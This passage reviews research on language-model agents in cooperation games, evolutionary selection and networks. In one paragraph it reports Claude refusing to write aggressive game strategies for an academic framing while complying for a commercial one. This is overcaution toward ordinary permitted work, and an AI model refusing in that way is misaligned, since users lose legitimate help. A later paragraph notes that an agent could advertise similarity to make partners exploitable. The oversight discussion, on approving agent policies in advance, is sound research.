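Aggression usually did worse than chance. The payoffs explain the exception, GPT-4o's 66%. With eight aggressive players and two with each of the other attitudes, all three attitudes average 1.94 points a round, so selection has almost no effect. Selection would favour aggression with one more aggressive player and disfavour it with one fewer.

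Errors mostly helped aggressive programs. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because a deliberate defection is harder to recognise when it could be an accident. Their payoffs also fit the simpler explanation that errors removed the cooperators' advantage. When Claude had criticised its own drafts, a pair of its cooperative programs earned 2.86 points a round without errors and 2.05 with them. With errors, every pairing of attitudes earned between 1.95 and 2.24, and the outcomes of 37% and 60% are close to chance.

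Self-criticism raised the average score of GPT-4o's aggressive programs against cooperative ones from 2.09 to 2.57, largely because the aggressive programs cooperated more. Whether the models would write aggressive strategies also depended on the story used to describe the game. Claude often refused to write one for academics deciding whether to share findings, but stopped refusing when the story was about commercial engineers.

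### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Once a model has written a program, running it takes no further calls to the model, which makes large populations affordable. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 programs per game under a "Collective" prompt, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 under a "Selfish" prompt, with words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested".

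The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, the pot doubles before everyone shares it. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group gives up 1 point each. In the common-pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and defectors take twice as much as cooperators. If everyone defects at once, the stock is permanently gone. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so no program could single out a defector.

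In the evolutionary test, 512 simulated users each had a model and an attitude. They played in random groups of four or 64. Each user then compared earnings with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. The table gives the average state after 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total payoff to 100% for the highest.

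| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, the Selfish attitude took over in all three games. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance in how players are grouped, since some groups of four consist entirely of Collective users, who can do well enough for others to copy them. In the public goods game, group size also changes how much a player loses by contributing. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/n points, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. The net loss is therefore almost twice as large in the larger group, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this loss from the effect of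 size itself.

The models also failed under different conditions. In the public goods game, Gemini's programs kept welfare fairly high even when all of them were Selfish, because they still cooperated a good deal before the last round. Welfare among Claude's and GPT's programs collapsed once the Collective share fell to around 40%. In the common-pool game, groups of four Gemini programs did well with every mixture of Selfish and Collective programs, but groups of 64 reached only half the possible welfare even when all of them were Collective.

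### Reading a strategy before use

Willis and colleagues argue that people should approve an agent's policy rather than its individual moves, which come too fast and too often to check. If the strategy is written in advance, a developer can read the description, run the program against chosen histories and reject it before it plays. In a seven-round game among four players, each past round can have zero to three cooperating partners, which gives 4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 possible histories, and the team ran every program against all of them. A model that decides each move afresh could not be checked so thoroughly. Writing the strategy first also separates a model's strategic choices from its mistakes in reading a long record of moves.

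Inspection has limits. In the common-pool game, Gemini's programs would have passed a test in groups of four and then failed in groups of 64, so a program needs to be tested in the kind of group it will play in. The number of possible histories grows so quickly with the number of players and rounds that they can't all be checked in large groups. Approval also means little unless the agent runs the approved program and cannot depart from it. In the evolutionary test, users copied one another's model and attitude without seeing any code, so an unsafe program could replace a safe one that carried the same label.

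### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

A group of agents can succeed even if none of them responds to what is at stake. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a collective-risk game with a variable risk. Six players each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, they all lose their remaining savings with probability p.

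If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each has an expected payoff of 40(1 − p), where p is the risk of losing everything. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so a group maximizes its expected payoff by contributing nothing below that risk and exactly 120 units in total above it. Each of five models played in groups of six copies of itself, at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 1.

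| Model | Units contributed per player at zero risk | Groups that reached the target | Share of the attainable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive risk. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a 90% risk and none did at 10%. Qwen typically contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups narrowly missed the target. Grok kept contributing after the target was met.

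Great caution might explain paying 20 units at a low risk, but not at zero risk, when the money protects nothing and goes to nobody. The prompt was part of the cause, because it never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, zero-risk contributions fell to 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. Even with that addition, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which option paid better, yet their contributions under the original prompt hardly changed with the risk.

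A strategy that works among copies of one model can fail in a mixed group. Groups made up only of Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did. If all six agents contribute exactly an equal share, the total only just meets the target, so the other 19 groups fell short when Qwen didn't make its last payment.

Selection had opposite effects depending on how many agents took part. Within one group, whoever contributes least always earns most, so selection favoured Qwen in a population of six that formed a single group. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% if the model was picked at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. A plausible reason is that an agent that makes its own group fail now earns less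 than agents in other groups. Willis and colleagues enlarged the group that shares a payoff, whereas here only the population grows and the group stays at six. The result did not hold under weak selection or when a model was removed from the set of candidates.

### CoopEval's four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues asked which changes to the rules lead selfishly instructed models to cooperate. They told every model to maximise its own points. The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The four dilemmas were:

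- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a public goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with another, who decides whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers pick a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one gains $2 at the other's expense.

In a single round with no added rules, all the newer models defected, usually in 100% of cases. Only GPT-4o cooperated, about half the time in general but about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The newer models defected whether or not they reasoned at length, so reasoning cannot be the only cause of low cooperation in one-off games.

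Repetition keeps the same players together. Reputation gives each player a new random partner every round, along with a record of that partner's recent games. In both, the continuation probability was 0.8 and players saw the last three rounds.

Mediation lets players delegate their move to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for anyone who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects, so delegating earns the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting.

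A contract moves points between players according to what they do. If a player who defects on a cooperator must give the cooperator 1.5 points, the defector earns 1.5 instead of 3, and the cooperator earns 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The models in CoopEval proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection, starting with all six models equally common and letting those with higher payoffs spread for 1,000 steps.

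| Rules | Average score, models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models' score fell from 0.59 with a lasting partner to 0.32 with a new one each round, and to 0.23 when they also saw what earlier partners had done. The first two scores each have a margin of error of about 0.14, so the size of the fall is uncertain. In theory the fuller record should help, because it shows whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

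The models seem to have used the records badly. Under reputation, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. They also cooperated more when the record was shorter or the game was less likely to continue. A lower chance of continuing should weaken the reason to cooperate, so concern for their future reputation is unlikely to have driven their choices. Partners were assigned at random in these games, and a reputation may be worth more when agents choose their partners.

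In CoopEval, selection raised the score to nearly 1 under repetition, mediation and contracts, whereas in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64 it led to near-universal selfishness. Selection strengthens whichever behaviour the rules reward, and these three mechanisms make defectors lose by defecting. A lasting partner can retaliate, and a mediator or contract makes defection unprofitable immediately. In a group of 64, the other 63 players see only a total, so they cannot direct a response at a defector. The instructions do not explain the different results, because every CoopEval model had selfish ones. The near-perfect scores come from a contest among six general-purpose models, none built to exploit the others, and mediation and contracts need an outside enforcer. CoopEval has no such score for reputation, because a model's score there depends on the whole mixture of partners and the team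 saw no sensible way to run the same simulation.

Rivalry between teams may also raise cooperation. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, divided six copies of a small model into two teams and let either player end a match early. For two of the three models they tried, cooperation was highest when agents played both teammates and rivals. But these agents were also given a different prompt. Agents without teams were told to maximise their own score, while those who played both teammates and rivals were told to maximise their team's score as well, which gave them a direct reason to cooperate in the six of 15 pairings that were between teammates.

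### When the partner is a copy

Unlike people, many language-model agents in a population may run the same model. An agent might therefore treat its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose.

Suppose that with probability r the partner makes the same choice as the agent, because both follow the same reasoning. Otherwise the partner cooperates with some probability q, whatever the agent does. The agent's expected payoffs are then:

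- if it cooperates, rb + (1 − r)qb − c;
- if it defects, (1 − r)qb.

The terms with q cancel, and cooperating is better when

rb > c

The result depends on what an unmatched partner does. If r is the total chance that the two moves agree, and the partner otherwise does the opposite, then cooperating earns rb − c and defecting earns (1 − r)b, so cooperating earns more when (2r − 1)b > c. At b = 2c, this requires r above 75%, compared with 50% in the first version. In both conditions, b is multiplied by how much more likely the partner is to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when it defects. The same difference measures assortment in a population.

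An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* acts on this comparison. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent considers only the effects of its choice. If its move has no influence on the partner's, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c without changing the probability that the partner cooperates. A causal reasoner therefore defects at any value of r, even 100%.

The case for the evidential view is clearest with exact copies. Two exact copies always make the same move, so each gets either b − c or nothing, and a reasoner that defects picks the worse outcome. Causal decision theorists reply that the partner's move may already be recorded when the agent decides. Whatever that move is, defecting leaves the agent better off by c, and cooperating would only give it good news about something it can't change. A past correlation may also break down once one of the agents considers how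 to exploit it. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, is a third view. It treats the two copies' moves as the output of one computation, so an agent deciding what that computation returns decides both moves.

An operator that installs one program in two agents causes both of their moves, so under either theory it should install one that cooperates with its copy. The dispute remains when two owners independently choose the same model. When selection works by agents copying higher earners, cooperators gain on defectors whenever assortment times b exceeds c, no matter how the agents reason.

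### Models told how similar their partner is

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and asked for ten decisions at each level. Their theory assumes that if the agent switches moves, its partner also switches with probability r and otherwise keeps its move. For this game, the theory puts the threshold for cooperation at 50%, which matches rb > c when b = 2c.

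Six models behaved much as an evidential reasoner would. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Models that calculated an expected payoff in their written reasoning usually assumed that an unmatched partner would defect, which gives a threshold for cooperating of 50%. A few assumed that the partner would do the opposite of whatever they chose, which gives 75%.

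GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%, and tended to describe its partner as a separate decision-maker, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 fit neither theory, because it cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The cooperation was mostly not altruistic, since the agents nearly always reasoned from their own payoff and seldom from the total for both players.

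On the evidential view, a similarity score matters only if it helps predict the partner's choice in this game. The models were poor at judging that. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to coin tosses, and the source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated similarity in random coin tosses or die rolls as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when that score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Neither decision theory supports cooperating for these reasons.

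With real scores, the source did matter, because different tests produced different numbers. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the models agreed so rarely that they defected almost every time and gained only 2% of what full cooperation would have added. When each model instead read its partner's answers and explanations to the same questions and judged the similarity itself, it gave much higher scores, and the pairs gained 62%. They gained 73% when the scores came from agreement on moral questions. The higher gains do not show that the models judged similarity well. Some partners always defected, and a high score would have made other models easier for them to exploit. An agent could also deliberately make others easier to exploit by advertising its similarity to them.

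### Programs that can read each other

A partner's program is harder to fake than a score. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it moves. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both receive R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and receives at most P, the payoff for mutual defection, so neither gains by switching, even in a single round. A causal reasoner can accept this argument, because changing one program causes the other to change its move.

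Under the test for identical text, one extra space is enough to make two equally cooperative programs defect on each other. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a more tolerant design, in which players submit policies that respond to a measure of how different the two policies are. Kundu and colleagues point out that this work took the measure as given, and their own experiments show how hard it is to construct a reliable one.

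Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) evaluated language models in games where the players' programs can read each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues left that mechanism for future work, so CoopEval does not compare it with contracts or mediation. The strategies from Willis and colleagues' two studies would be natural candidates for such a test because they are already written as code, though in both studies a program received only the history of moves and never its partner's code.

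## Language models on fixed networks

A neighbour's earnings do not change a language model's parameters, so nothing makes the model copy successful neighbours. Unless an experimenter adds a copying rule, any increase in cooperation from a fixed network must therefore come mainly through reciprocity. The two most direct tests also limit reciprocity, because each agent must make the same move with all its neighbours.

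### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rings

Han and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 nearly the same instructions that Rand and colleagues had given people in their ring experiments. Some games had eight agents with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Others had 25 agents and covered all nine combinations of k and b/c, with each set to 2, 4 or 6. Each experiment ran five times. After every round, each agent received each neighbour's choice and the number of points that neighbour had gained or lost.

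In the eight-agent games, GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did. GPT-3.5 did not sustain cooperation on the ring. It tended to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which people did not do.

In the larger games, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the values of k and b/c. GPT-4 cooperated a lot when k was 2, especially if b/c was above k, and much less on denser rings where b/c was no higher than k. GPT-4's pattern resembles the b/c and degree rule, but the mechanism behind the rule was missing. A cooperator gives up c for every neighbour, so it earns more than a defector only if the share of cooperators among its neighbours exceeds the share among the defector's by more than c/b, which is 17 percentage points at b/c = 6. In Han and colleagues' games, defectors earned more than cooperators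 even when b/c was above k, so cooperators were not clustered enough to benefit. GPT-4 may simply have responded to the number of points it had to give up by cooperating, which was 10 per neighbour, or 20 with two neighbours and 60 with six.

GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed, possibly because it tends not to forgive defection, as Akata and colleagues had found in games with one partner. On a ring, a neighbour that has defected remains a neighbour in the next round. If GPT-4 retaliates, it also hurts its other neighbour, which may retaliate in turn. New neighbours have not defected against GPT-4 before, so it has nothing to retaliate for. This explanation is a guess, because Han and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

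The instructions make the result harder to interpret. According to the sample dialogue in their preprint, Han and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory, that the game was a prisoner's dilemma, and to get as many points as it could. GPT-4's moves could reflect its own strategy, its prediction of how people behave, or textbook advice about the game. Han and colleagues wanted to find out whether the two models could stand in for people, and the experiment is good evidence that they were poor stand-ins. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-4 would act as itself.

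A further test comes close to measuring the models' responses directly. One agent had four neighbours, all of which cooperated for five rounds. Then one, two or three of them switched to defection. Han and colleagues ran this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral, but they describe the results in two incompatible ways:

| Model | In the results | In the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Cooperates with cooperators, almost never when three of the four defect | Drifts towards random play, but defects more as defectors increase |
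| Claude | The same as GPT-4 | Plays at random, whatever its neighbours do |
| Mixtral | Cooperates about half the time or less | Defects more as defectors increase |
| GPT-3.5 | Cooperates about half the time or less | Plays at random |

The accounts agree only that GPT-4 responded to defectors and that GPT-3.5 mostly did not. They also disagree about the main experiment. The discussion describes GPT-4 as cooperating whenever b/c is at least k, but later describes both models as barely sensitive to b/c or k.

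### Llama 4 in place of the Spanish pupils

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the much larger human experiment with 1,229 Spanish pupils. They put a language model at each of the 625 places on the square grid and the 604 places on the unequal network, and kept the pupils' payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0. Each agent saw what its neighbours had done in the previous round and what they had earned per link. The researchers named the moves green and brown in the prompt to make the game harder to recognise. In a control condition, they reshuffled the links every round, in the same order as in the original experiments.

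Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, first played on the fixed grid. Their cooperation rates differed widely, with Qwen3 32B cooperating most. Llama 4 came closest to the pupils, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the other conditions. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

| Condition | People | Llama 4 |
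|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed links | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Unequal network, fixed links | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, reshuffled links | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Unequal network, reshuffled links | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Llama 4's cooperation also fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as the pupils' had. In both groups, cooperation was about the same on the two fixed networks, so neither the hubs nor the grid gave cooperators a special advantage.

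Fixing the links had no consistent effect on Llama 4. It cooperated 5 points more with fixed links than with reshuffled ones on the grid, and 5 points less on the unequal network. People cooperated about 8 points more with fixed links on both networks, although the order of play may explain part of that gap. GPT-4 had cooperated less with fixed neighbours on a ring.

The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to really contradict each other. Han and colleagues named the game and asked the models to act human, while Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues disguised the moves and asked the agents to earn as much as they could. GPT-4 had the whole conversation in its context, whereas Llama 4's prompt covered only the previous round. The models, payoffs and group sizes also differed. Together, the experiments show that a fixed network does not reliably raise cooperation among language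 models that decide for themselves, but they cannot show which of these differences matters.

Llama 4's fit on the fixed grid is partly a result of selection. Among nine models with widely varying cooperation rates, one is likely to land near the human average by luck. The other three conditions are a fairer test, and there Llama 4 missed the human average by 9, 5 and 4 points. Simply assuming that people cooperated 36.8% of the time in every condition, as they did on the fixed grid, would have given errors of 4, 8 and 5 points, which are slightly smaller on average.

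### Similar averages, different behaviour

Cooperation rates varied much less among Llama 4's 625 agents on the fixed grid than among people. If every agent had cooperated with the same 29.1% probability in each of 51 rounds, chance alone would have given their individual rates a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The actual figure was 6.9, barely more than chance would produce. The same calculation for the human pupils gives 6.8 points, but their actual standard deviation was 17.0, with some cooperating most of the time and others hardly ever.

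Llama 4's agents varied much more on the unequal network than on the grid, probably because they had different numbers of neighbours. An agent with two neighbours gets a different prompt from an agent with 16, while on the grid every agent has four. The human pupils varied about as much on both networks, which suggests that most of their variation came from differences between individual pupils.

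Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how far individual cooperation rates in one population would have to shift, on average, to match those in another. Llama 4 was 9.1 points from the pupils on the fixed unequal network and 13.6 on the reshuffled grid. A simulated population in which everyone cooperated at random with the pupils' average probability was closer, at 7.4 and 12.5 points. On the reshuffled unequal network, Llama 4 was closer than the random population, at 10.9 points against 12.6.

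The agents also decided differently from people. The pupils were moody conditional cooperators, meaning that cooperating neighbours encouraged them only after they had cooperated themselves. Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours, often more strongly than people did. On the fixed grid, its chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from the pupils' by about 39 points on average. After defecting, it responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from the pupils. The pattern was stable across 20 repetitions.

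Two populations can have the same average cooperation rate but follow very different rules. For example, agents that cooperate 60% of the time after cooperating and 20% of the time after defecting settle at one third cooperation overall. So do agents that cooperate 20% of the time after cooperating and 40% of the time after defecting. Runs of cooperation last two and a half rounds on average in the first population and one and a quarter in the second. A partner that has just seen an agent cooperate should therefore expect it to cooperate again much more often in the first population.

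This matters when researchers use models in place of people to test a change to a network. The effect of giving each person an extra cooperating neighbour depends on how people respond to cooperating neighbours, and Llama 4 gets that response wrong. Its average cooperation rate could match the human average in the original experiment and still move in the wrong direction after the change.

Some pupils may have played at random, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose each move at random, with equal probability. On the fixed grid, the correlation between round-to-round changes in the human and simulated averages rose from 0.28 to 0.47. But they chose that proportion after comparing several with the same human data, and the agents' responses to their neighbours still did not match the pupils'. Changing the models' personas or the randomness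 of their output made little difference either. The behaviour of Qwen3 32B, tested as a check, was also less varied than people's.

### Assigned personalities and hubs

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found much larger network effects, but had written the differences between agents into their prompts. Each of the 50 agents had one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, which combine four either-or traits. The agents ran on the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and played 20 rounds at the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could treat each neighbour differently. The prompt listed their past moves with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type and the share of all their neighbours that had cooperated in the last round.

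Personality strongly affected cooperation even without a network. In games between two agents, the "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and the "thinking" types 22%. The personality descriptions come close to specifying these strategies. Several feeling types are described as valuing "harmony and cooperation", while thinking types are more often described as efficient or goal-oriented.

Qiu then changed the personalities of the hubs on a *scale-free* network, in which a few agents have many links and most have few. The five best-connected agents all received the same type:

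| Personality of the five hubs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| ENTJ, a thinking type described as a commander | 28.0% |
| Assigned at random, like everyone else's | 43.8% |
| ESFJ, a feeling type described as valuing harmony | 67.5% |

The widely quoted rise in cooperation from 28% to 67% compares unfriendly hubs with friendly ones. Compared with random assignment, friendly hubs raised cooperation by 24 percentage points. The order of the three conditions stayed the same in two further runs and in networks of 100 and 300 agents, but the size of the effect varied. In one run, friendly hubs raised cooperation by only 6 points over random assignment.

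Friendly hubs raise the cooperation rate partly through their own choices, because Qiu's rate appears to be the share of links on which both agents cooperate. Suppose half the links connect a hub to a non-hub agent, and these neighbours cooperate 49% of the time whatever the hubs do. Replacing hubs that cooperate 22% of the time with hubs that cooperate 76% of the time would raise mutual cooperation on those links from 11% to 37%. That would add about 13 points to the average for the whole network, a third of the difference between networks with unfriendly hubs and networks with friendly ones. The rest must come from other agents reacting to the hubs.

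Those reactions do not look much like reciprocity. When Qiu removed the record of past moves with each partner, average cooperation barely changed. Removing the sentence about the neighbours' last moves reduced cooperation from about 45% to 25%. Agents without a personality of their own still treated partners differently, following the stereotype for each partner's personality label. If an agent cooperates because the prompt says its partner is an ESFJ, the hub's influence comes from its label rather than its actions.

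The network amplified these differences, because an agent with many links plays more games and appears in more neighbours' prompts. But Qiu's design changes the mixture of personalities as well as their positions. Giving the same five personalities to five agents with few links would show how much position adds. Hubs also work differently here than in Santos and Pacheco's theory, where they matter because their neighbours copy them.

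Qiu also compared four kinds of network, assigning personalities at random. *Clustering* is the share of an agent's neighbours that are linked to one another, and *path length* is the average number of links between two agents.

| Network | Clustering | Path length | Cooperation in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four links each | 0.09 | 3.0 | 48%, 65%, 52% |
| Small-world, few shortcuts | 0.34 | 3.6 | 46%, 63%, 51% |
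| Small-world, many shortcuts | 0.14 | 3.0 | 37%, 58%, 48% |
| Scale-free | 0.26 | 2.5 | 42%, 55%, 46% |

Qiu concludes that clustering protects cooperators and that shortcuts let exploitation spread. The regular network does not support this, because it had the most cooperation and the least clustering. Its paths were also shorter than those of the small-world network with few shortcuts. Inequality in the number of links per agent fits the results better. Every agent on the regular network has four links, shortcuts make the numbers less equal, and the scale-free network is the most unequal. Cooperation fell in that order in two of these three runs and in both larger networks. But cooperation on the same regular design varied by 17 points between runs, more than the largest difference between networks within any run.

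Results for two other small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave little support for an effect of network structure. Gemma's cooperation rate was 14.3% on the regular network and 13.2% on the small-world network with many shortcuts, while Qwen's rates were 6.3% and 5.1%. Gemma cooperated most on the scale-free network, at 18.2%.

### When successful prompts spread

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reintroduced copying. Its 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma using strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations, so the population could change while the model stayed the same.

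Cooperation survived in all three languages and on every network, and was highest on scale-free networks. It fluctuated sharply on the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone, and on the star, where one central agent is linked to all the others. French-language populations were the most volatile, Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and English ones kept a balance of strategies.

These results are closer to the theory of fixed networks than are those of Han and colleagues or Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. More cooperative agents had higher fitness on most networks, but not on the complete network or the star. In theory, selection can never favour unconditional cooperation on either of these two networks under death-birth updating and weak selection. The success of scale-free networks also matches the simulations in which agents copy well-connected high earners. These similarities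 are only suggestive, because GPT-4o agents can also reciprocate and the results depend on how prompts replicate and mutate.

Neither the network's structure nor the initial strategies alone can explain the outcome. The network helps by affecting which prompts earn enough to be copied under a rule the experimenters set. deCurto and deZarza (2026) reached a similar conclusion with populations of up to 80 language-model agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, where cooperating is best only if the partner also cooperates. Coordination emerged only when they built evolutionary update rules into the agents' behaviour. The network then affected both how much agents cooperated and how equally they shared the gains.

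### Predicting a network from one agent

Running hundreds of agents on every possible network is expensive. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) instead measures how one agent responds to its neighbours and calculates from that what a whole network would do. It studies whether agents share a post, which is simpler than cooperation because agents cannot take back a post they have shared.

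Each agent was a copy of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and had no memory. Baumann and Starnini showed each agent a political post, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked for a yes or no. They asked each question 200 times and recorded the share of yes answers as f(m, k). They did this for 147 values of k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

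An agent gets another chance to share whenever more of its contacts do, so they first combined the answers. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.2 when one contact has shared and 0.5 when two have. The chance that it declines both times is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has shared with probability 0.6 by the time two contacts have. The calculation for the network then goes as follows:

1. Start with the share of agents that post at the outset, and treat it as the chance that any given contact has shared.
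2. For an agent with k contacts, work out how likely it is that 0, 1, 2 or more of them have shared.
3. Use the measured answers to find how likely the agent is to have shared, and average over agents with different numbers of contacts. Well-connected agents count for more, because more links lead to them.
4. Repeat with the new share until it stops changing.

This mean-field calculation predicted well how far posts spread in full simulations with the language model on three kinds of network with 1,000 agents. It also predicted the *tipping point*, the smallest initial share of posters that sets off a cascade through most of the network. One post, about defunding the police, spread slightly more easily than predicted.

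The measurement had to include an agent's number of contacts (k) as well as the fraction of them who had shared a post. An agent almost never shared a post when two of its ten contacts had done so, but shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over all values of k and used only the fraction, their predictions for scale-free networks were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. Only 11% of the agents in these networks had ten or more contacts, but the many values of k from ten upwards made up 94% of the average, so the calculation treated typical agents as if they were hubs. The size of the error also depended on the post, so knowing the shape of the network was not enough to correct it.

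The good predictions are not very surprising, because an agent that sees only a post and two numbers cannot respond to anything else, so a table of its answers describes it completely. It is more useful to know that the predictions fail badly if the measurement leaves out something the agent responds to. Such an omission may explain why Qiu could not predict network outcomes from games between pairs. The pair prompts contained no information about other neighbours, and removing that information from the network prompts nearly halved cooperation.

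### A response curve for cooperation

The same approach should work for cooperation if the calculation updates every agent's move each round instead of only adding new sharers, because a cooperator can defect in the next round. Baumann and Starnini name reversible behaviour as a possible extension, but have tested the method only on sharing.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model many times what it would do after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of its four neighbours cooperated. Han and colleagues ran a small version of this test. The last row of the table shows how often an agent would see each number of cooperators if 60% of the population cooperated and its neighbours were a random sample.

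| Neighbours that cooperated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent cooperates next (invented) | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| How often an agent sees this | 2.6% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 13.0% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each column and adding the results gives cooperation in the next round:

0.05 × 0.026 + 0.10 × 0.154 + 0.50 × 0.346 + 0.90 × 0.346 + 0.95 × 0.130 ≈ 0.62

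Cooperation rises from 60% to 62%. Repeating the calculation with 62% gives 65%, and with further repetitions cooperation keeps rising until it settles at about 92%. If 40% cooperate at the start, cooperation falls to about 8% instead. The tipping point is 50%, which isn't obvious from any single agent's responses.

Now put agents that respond to the same fractions on a ring with two neighbours each. They cooperate 5% of the time if neither neighbour cooperated, 50% if one did and 95% if both did. If a share x of the population cooperates, the share in the next round is

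0.05(1 − x)² + 0.50 × 2x(1 − x) + 0.95x² = 0.05 + 0.9x

which leads to 50% cooperation from any starting point. The tipping point has disappeared. With only two neighbours, an agent often sees one cooperator and one defector even when most of the population cooperates, so a majority has less chance to reinforce itself. A network can therefore change the outcome even if no agent copies another, plans ahead or knows what the network looks like.

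Llama 4's next move depended on its own last move as well as its neighbours' last moves, so an experimenter would need to measure separate curves for agents that had just cooperated and agents that had just defected. They would also need curves for each number of neighbours that occurs on the network, because a model might respond differently to one defector among two neighbours than to eight among 16. The payoffs and wording would have to stay the same, because changing either affects how often models cooperate.

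The calculation also assumes that neighbours are a random sample of the population. This assumption fails on grids and rings, where the same agents keep influencing one another, so patches of cooperation and defection can form side by side. An experimenter could instead simulate the actual network and draw each agent's move at random from the measured curves, without querying the model again.

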